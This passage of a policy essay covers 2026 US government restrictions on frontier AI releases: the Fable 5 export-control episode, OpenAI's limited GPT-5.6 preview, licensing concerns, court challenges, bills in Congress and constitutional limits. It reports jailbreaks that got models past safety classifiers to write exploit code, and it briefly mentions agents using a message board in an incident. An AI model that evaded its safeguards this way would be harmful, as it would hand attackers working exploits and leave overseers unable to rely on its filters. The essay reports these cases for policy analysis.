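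The jailbreak seems to have been minor. Anthropic wrote on 12 June that the demonstration it had reviewed had found a few simple, already known vulnerabilities. On 30 June it added that Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit one of them. The company then tested weaker models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration.

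Anthropic attributes the result to how it sets its classifiers. They block dangerous requests and, as a safety margin, many that are probably harmless. A user who tricks the classifiers slightly may get an answer to a request within this margin without getting anything dangerous. Anthropic believes Amazon's researchers got only answers of this kind.

The comparison with weaker models shows that the demonstration gave attackers little they didn't already have, but on harder code, the same request might have led Fable 5 to flaws that weaker models can't find. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to its strongest models, but its announcement doesn't describe a test on harder code.

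According to Anthropic, the new filter blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. It also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming, which makes the product less useful.

The government has said less about its evidence. Jeffrey Kessler heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the Commerce Department. At a House hearing in July, a member asked him about a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House. Kessler replied that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026). When pressed on who had done the evaluation, he pointed to CAISI.

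That answer is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement that CAISI researchers had found even the original safeguards extremely strong. Perhaps CAISI thought the safeguards were good but the model was so capable that a small gap still mattered. Or perhaps the NSA's check of Amazon's findings had more influence. Outsiders cannot tell unless both agencies publish something.

### How OpenAI came to limit GPT-5.6

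OpenAI was preparing to launch GPT-5.6 while Fable 5 was unavailable. On 24 June its chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed the model with Lutnick, who wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House science office asked OpenAI to start with a small group of approved partners, which a source told Axios was because of the model's "Mythos-like" capability. The US government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance.

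OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it gave the model to a limited group. Quartz (2026) reports that 20 partners were to get access and that Altman told staff the government was approving access "customer by customer". In its public announcement, OpenAI said only that it had told the government about the partners' participation.

OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says this kind of access process should not become "the long-term default" because it keeps the best tools from ordinary users, businesses, security teams and partners abroad. OpenAI called the preview a short-term step and said it was working with the administration on a repeatable process for later models. OpenAI judged that GPT-5.6 Sol fell short of its "Critical" threshold for hacking. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, the model found bugs and some of the building blocks of an exploit, but it did not produce a complete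 working exploit on its own.

CAISI ran more tests during the preview, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the green light, and the company announced a public launch for 9 July. The source did not say what CAISI had tested or found. A White House official rejected the term "green light" and said that "no such permission is required or granted" and that the companies alone decide when to release a model.

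The government treated Fable 5 more harshly than GPT-5.6, although Fable 5's known jailbreak was less serious. AISI had found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of its tests on GPT-5.6 before launch, while the jailbreak Amazon found in Fable 5 was narrow. Yet GPT-5.6 reached the public after 13 days in limited release, and Fable 5 was unavailable to everyone for almost three weeks. There may be good reasons for the difference, since OpenAI had added protections against the attacks AISI reported, and Anthropic's model may have been better at writing exploits. But the difference also fits the critics' suspicion that a company's relations with the White House affect how officials treat its models.

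### Is this a licensing system?

In an article published by the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, Adam Conner argues that the administration has created a licensing system without admitting it. He concedes that no single step amounts to one, but says officials now set the standard a model must meet, choose who gets it early and influence when the public can have it. He used the phrase "de facto" licensing again in Lawfare in October.

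He worries most about favouritism. Under secret rules, an administration could give one political party early access to a model before an election, or delay a company while letting its competitor go ahead. He offers no evidence that either has happened. He also accepts that another administration might have taken similar action against Mythos.

The administration relies on the clause in EO 14409 that rules out using section 3 to create a licensing requirement. Lutnick's letter did not breach that clause, because he used export law. But for 18 days Anthropic needed a licence to give Fable 5 to foreigners, and in practice this stopped it from giving the model to Americans too. Transformer's article argues that officials knew this would happen and used export controls to stop the release entirely. That is plausible, since they had tried hard to get Anthropic to withdraw the model, but their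 intentions are not on record.

Officials' statements make it hard to accept that companies have a free choice. Representative Ami Bera asked Kessler whether the government could force the next developer to come forward. Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's distribution if they did not follow the process in the June order. Lutnick wrote on 30 June that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. A week later, the White House official told Axios that the government does not grant such approval.

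OpenAI's behaviour gives the critics only limited support. A source told Axios that the company began working with the administration on GPT-5.6 before Anthropic withdrew its models. Fear of the same treatment may have made OpenAI more willing to accept a delay, but it cannot explain why the company started cooperating. Both cases also date from the weeks before the voluntary framework existed, when officials had no agreed procedure.

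A company releasing a new model in the United States ordinarily faces a request that the government may back with a legal order. "Licensing" is too strong a word for this, because a licensing system normally has an application, published conditions and a decision that the applicant can appeal, and this arrangement has none of them. It can be worse for the company than a licence, because the company can't know in advance what will satisfy officials.

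### Would the government's threat survive in court?

Mayer Brown identifies two legal grounds in Lutnick's letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Another rule lets BIS tell a company privately that it needs a licence because of an unacceptable risk that an item will reach foreign military intelligence. Lawyers call this notice an "is-informed" letter.

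Neither ground fits the case well. Commerce had considered controls on a model's weights, which someone can copy and carry abroad. Anthropic hosts its models, so customers never receive the weights. BIS had said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if nobody transfers the underlying technology or code. Congress was considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests the bill's supporters thought BIS did not already have it.

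The government could argue that the danger is in the model's answers, since a working exploit is itself technology. But those answers don't exist until somebody asks for them, and BIS has said that potential access does not count as a release, according to Harvard Law Review. The rule on foreign military intelligence also applies to particular countries, while Lutnick's requirement covered every foreigner, including Canadians.

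On 18 June four House members, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions about the decision (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Among other things, they asked whether unrestricted models had the same capability, what Anthropic would have to do to regain access, and whether Commerce had followed the consultation and public notice process that the 2018 law requires for emerging technologies.

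Kessler testified that is-informed letters, unlike ordinary licences, do not need approval from other departments. This may be right for the rule on military intelligence, but it doesn't settle whether the provision on emerging technologies required consultation.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, asked a court to overturn the directive, but the case was still pending when Lutnick withdrew the controls. Just Security had predicted that courts would quickly stop any attempt to require permits without a plausible legal basis. The Fable 5 case suggests that companies can't count on this, and that a legally weak threat can still change what they do. Anthropic's customers lost access within hours, and the company had more to gain from negotiating than from a lawsuit that might take months.

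### Releases since August

There is less evidence about later models. Officials evidently still had some influence over who could use the less restricted ones, since Anthropic was working with them in September to widen access to Mythos 5.1. That month, officials also reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from AISI.

Claude Fable 5.2 followed on 9 November. In June Anthropic had promised the government expanded early access to any model that materially advances the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to that model's safeguards. It also promised staff and computing power for the government's tests. These commitments would cover Fable 5.2 if it counts as such an advance. They don't give the government a veto, though after June the company would probably hesitate to release a model over officials' objections.

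If officials test a model and raise no objection, its launch looks the same whether or not they could have stopped it, so the launch doesn't show that the company was free to choose. A company that declined a review and launched anyway would be better evidence that testing is voluntary.

Journalists who follow the subject still see the system as an approval system. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, write that a bill requiring permission for each release would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. Frontier developers had already promised in the September accord to hire external safety auditors, and Hashim, Irwin and Ford report that the Super Intelligence Force has now given the companies until 31 December to do so.

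### Three proposals in Congress

Members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI by early December. Each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

| | FRONTIER Act, revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act, draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsor | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
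| Tester | Evaluation system under the new regulator; the July version relied on independent auditors | Evaluation system under the new regulator | Government evaluators inside AI companies |
| Trigger | The most advanced models; in the July version, duties also depended on the developer's size | Planned release of an advanced model | Advanced models, probably during development as well as at release |
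| Power to block | Yes, for dangerous models | Yes, because release needs approval | Yes, with a further power to limit how fast capabilities grow |
| Status | Revised bill, not law | Introduced on 3 December, not law | Discussion draft |

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, both Republicans, proposed the first version of the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, with Trahan, a Democrat, among the cosponsors. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), that version provided for independent audits, incident reports and uniform national standards intended to avoid differing state rules. Trahan's later revision leaves stronger state laws in place. Hashim and colleagues call it the least prescriptive of the three because it sets no binding federal safety standards.

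The MONITOR Act, which Schiff's office announced, is the only one of the three that would require permission for every release of an advanced model. The SAFE AI draft goes further in other ways, such as making developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm third parties, but most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

What triggers testing would determine which of the past year's problems a law could have caught. A rule that applies only to planned releases would, like EO 14409, have missed the research model behind most of the Hugging Face incident. Evaluators working inside the company might have noticed the agents' message board in May, but they would also see many more trade secrets and might come to rely on the company's staff to interpret what they saw.

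Approval before release would not have prevented the dispute over Fable 5 either, because Amazon's researchers reported their jailbreak after the launch. A law therefore also needs a procedure for recalling a model that sets a standard of evidence and gives the developer a chance to reply.

None of the proposals is close to becoming law. A new Congress takes office in January 2027, and sponsors would have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then.

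### Should testing be compulsory?

A voluntary system depends on the cooperation of the companies that most need testing. A careful developer will probably agree to a review, while one that is short of money or behind its competitors has more reason to refuse. The best reply is that cooperation is already widespread. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, points out that CAISI tests models from the leading companies without any new law. The institute also cites a proposal by Dean Ball and Kevin Frazier under which companies would share any model that has materially new capabilities a few weeks before release.

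Voluntary testing works as long as companies see a benefit in taking part. It is less likely to work for a developer that expects to fail, since a bad result could delay its launch. A legal duty to submit to testing would remove the option to refuse, and would add little burden for companies that already cooperate.

Supporters of voluntary testing also fear giving politicians a way to control the industry. The James Madison Institute warns that a well-intentioned "choke point" will become a political tool for whichever administration inherits it. In June, officials stopped a release without any licensing statute, which supports this fear but also weakens it as an argument against a law. A statute could require officials to give reasons, meet deadlines and defend the decision in court. On this view, a compulsory system with limits would give the government less arbitrary power than a voluntary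 system that it can back with threats.

This holds only if the statute also restrains the powers officials already have. Otherwise, the Commerce Department could bypass even a fair procedure set by Congress with another is-informed letter. The Center for American Progress proposes disclosure, judicial review and a possible congressional override for any restriction on a model, whatever authority the government uses. Of the safeguards under discussion, this one would do the most to prevent a repeat of what happened in June.

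Some in the industry want government rules. Anthropic wrote, on the day of the directive, that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Mark Pincus, an investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic, supports clear rules and told Axios that "it's hard to build when there's a moving target" (*AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*). Large developers may also favour regulation because they can afford to comply and smaller rivals can't, so their support doesn't prove that a rule is good.

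Fixed rules also have drawbacks. Siméon Campos, the founder of an AI start-up, warned that companies might game the benchmarks that a law relied on. A threshold written into a statute could also be out of date within a year. Congress could reduce both problems by setting the procedure in law and letting the regulator update the tests.

### The race with China

Sacks defended the action against Anthropic in mid-June. Two weeks later, after the request to OpenAI, he said President Trump's strategy for winning the AI race had been to favour innovation, and warned that "we deviate from that strategy at our peril". American companies could face delays that Chinese competitors do not. Axios reported at the time that two security evaluations had found Chinese systems level with the best US models on cybersecurity, and that customers were turning to cheap Chinese open models.

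If a Chinese open-weight model can already do what an American one can, holding back the American model mainly deprives defenders of a tool, since attackers can use the Chinese one. Anthropic's finding that Kimi K2.7 could reproduce the results in Amazon's report is a small example. This is a good argument against long delays and restrictions on models that add nothing to what is freely available.

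The concern about China is a weaker argument against testing. A delay like GPT-5.6's 13 days is short compared with the time a company spends developing a model, and much of the testing can happen before the model is finished. A test can also show that a model adds little to the danger, which is a reason to release it sooner. And if an American model is ahead, the Chinese intelligence services that Lutnick named could use a jailbreak to gain its abilities. The concern about China therefore supports quick tests with firm deadlines more than it supports having no tests.

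### Who would do the work?

The quality of a compulsory test depends on the agency that runs it. If the agency lacks staff, the law has to either let companies release models untested or make them wait. Allowing untested releases protects innovation but makes the test a formality. If companies have to wait, an understaffed agency controls when a large industry can release its models.

The Institute for Security and Technology thinks making developers liable for severe harm could help enforce their other duties. If victims could sue a developer whose model caused a disaster, the developer would have a reason to test thoroughly even when the government missed its deadline. But lawsuits are slow, and may be worth little against a small company that can't pay for the damage. The institute adds that OpenAI's June proposal for compulsory testing stated liability only as a principle, so somebody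 would still have to turn it into a workable legal standard.

EO 14409 has already created one thing a compulsory system would need, a government benchmark for dangerous ability. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that this benchmark is a stronger basis for reviewing models than President Biden's order provided, even though Trump's order rejects licensing. However, because the benchmark is secret, it would be a poor basis for a legal duty.

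These arguments support mandatory testing more strongly than they support making companies wait for permission to release a model. Mandatory testing would give the government information about every leading model and impose only a modest burden. A permission requirement depends on officials judging correctly, each time, whether a model is safe enough, and their record from June is not encouraging. A middle course would be to require the test but let the company release the model after a fixed period, which officials could extend only by showing evidence of a serious danger.

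### Constitutional limits

The president can't make AI testing compulsory alone. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman had no power to seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress or the Constitution, even during a war. A new statute would provide that authority for AI testing, but companies could still challenge its contents.

Their most promising argument concerns free speech. American courts are especially suspicious of *prior restraint*, in which the government blocks speech before it is published. In a close precedent from 1999, a panel of federal appeals judges ruled that the government could not require a licence to publish encryption source code abroad. The court later withdrew the decision so that more judges could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules in the meantime, and the courts never settled the question.

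The government would reply that it is regulating what a program can do, such as hacking a bank, and not the ideas in its output. That distinction is reasonable for a model that a company hosts and sells access to. It is weaker for open weights, because a researcher who posts them is publishing a file, much as the encryption researchers wanted to. The government's case would also be weaker if officials used a review to demand changes to the political views in a model's output, which Conner fears they might do in secret. A law that limited the review to defined technical dangers would be easier to defend.

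In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down Maryland's system for approving films before their release because it did not guarantee a quick decision or prompt review by a court. The ruling does not automatically apply to AI models, which may not count as speech the way films clearly do. Congress could still follow it as a precaution by giving the regulator a short deadline and requiring it to justify any refusal to allow a release before a judge.

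Compulsory access also raises a question about property, since testers may need to see weights, filters and internal policies. In a 1984 case, the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property that the government may not take without compensation, but that a company which submits information knowing how the government may use it has little ground for complaint later. The statute would therefore have to set out in advance which agencies can see a developer's secrets and what they can use them for.
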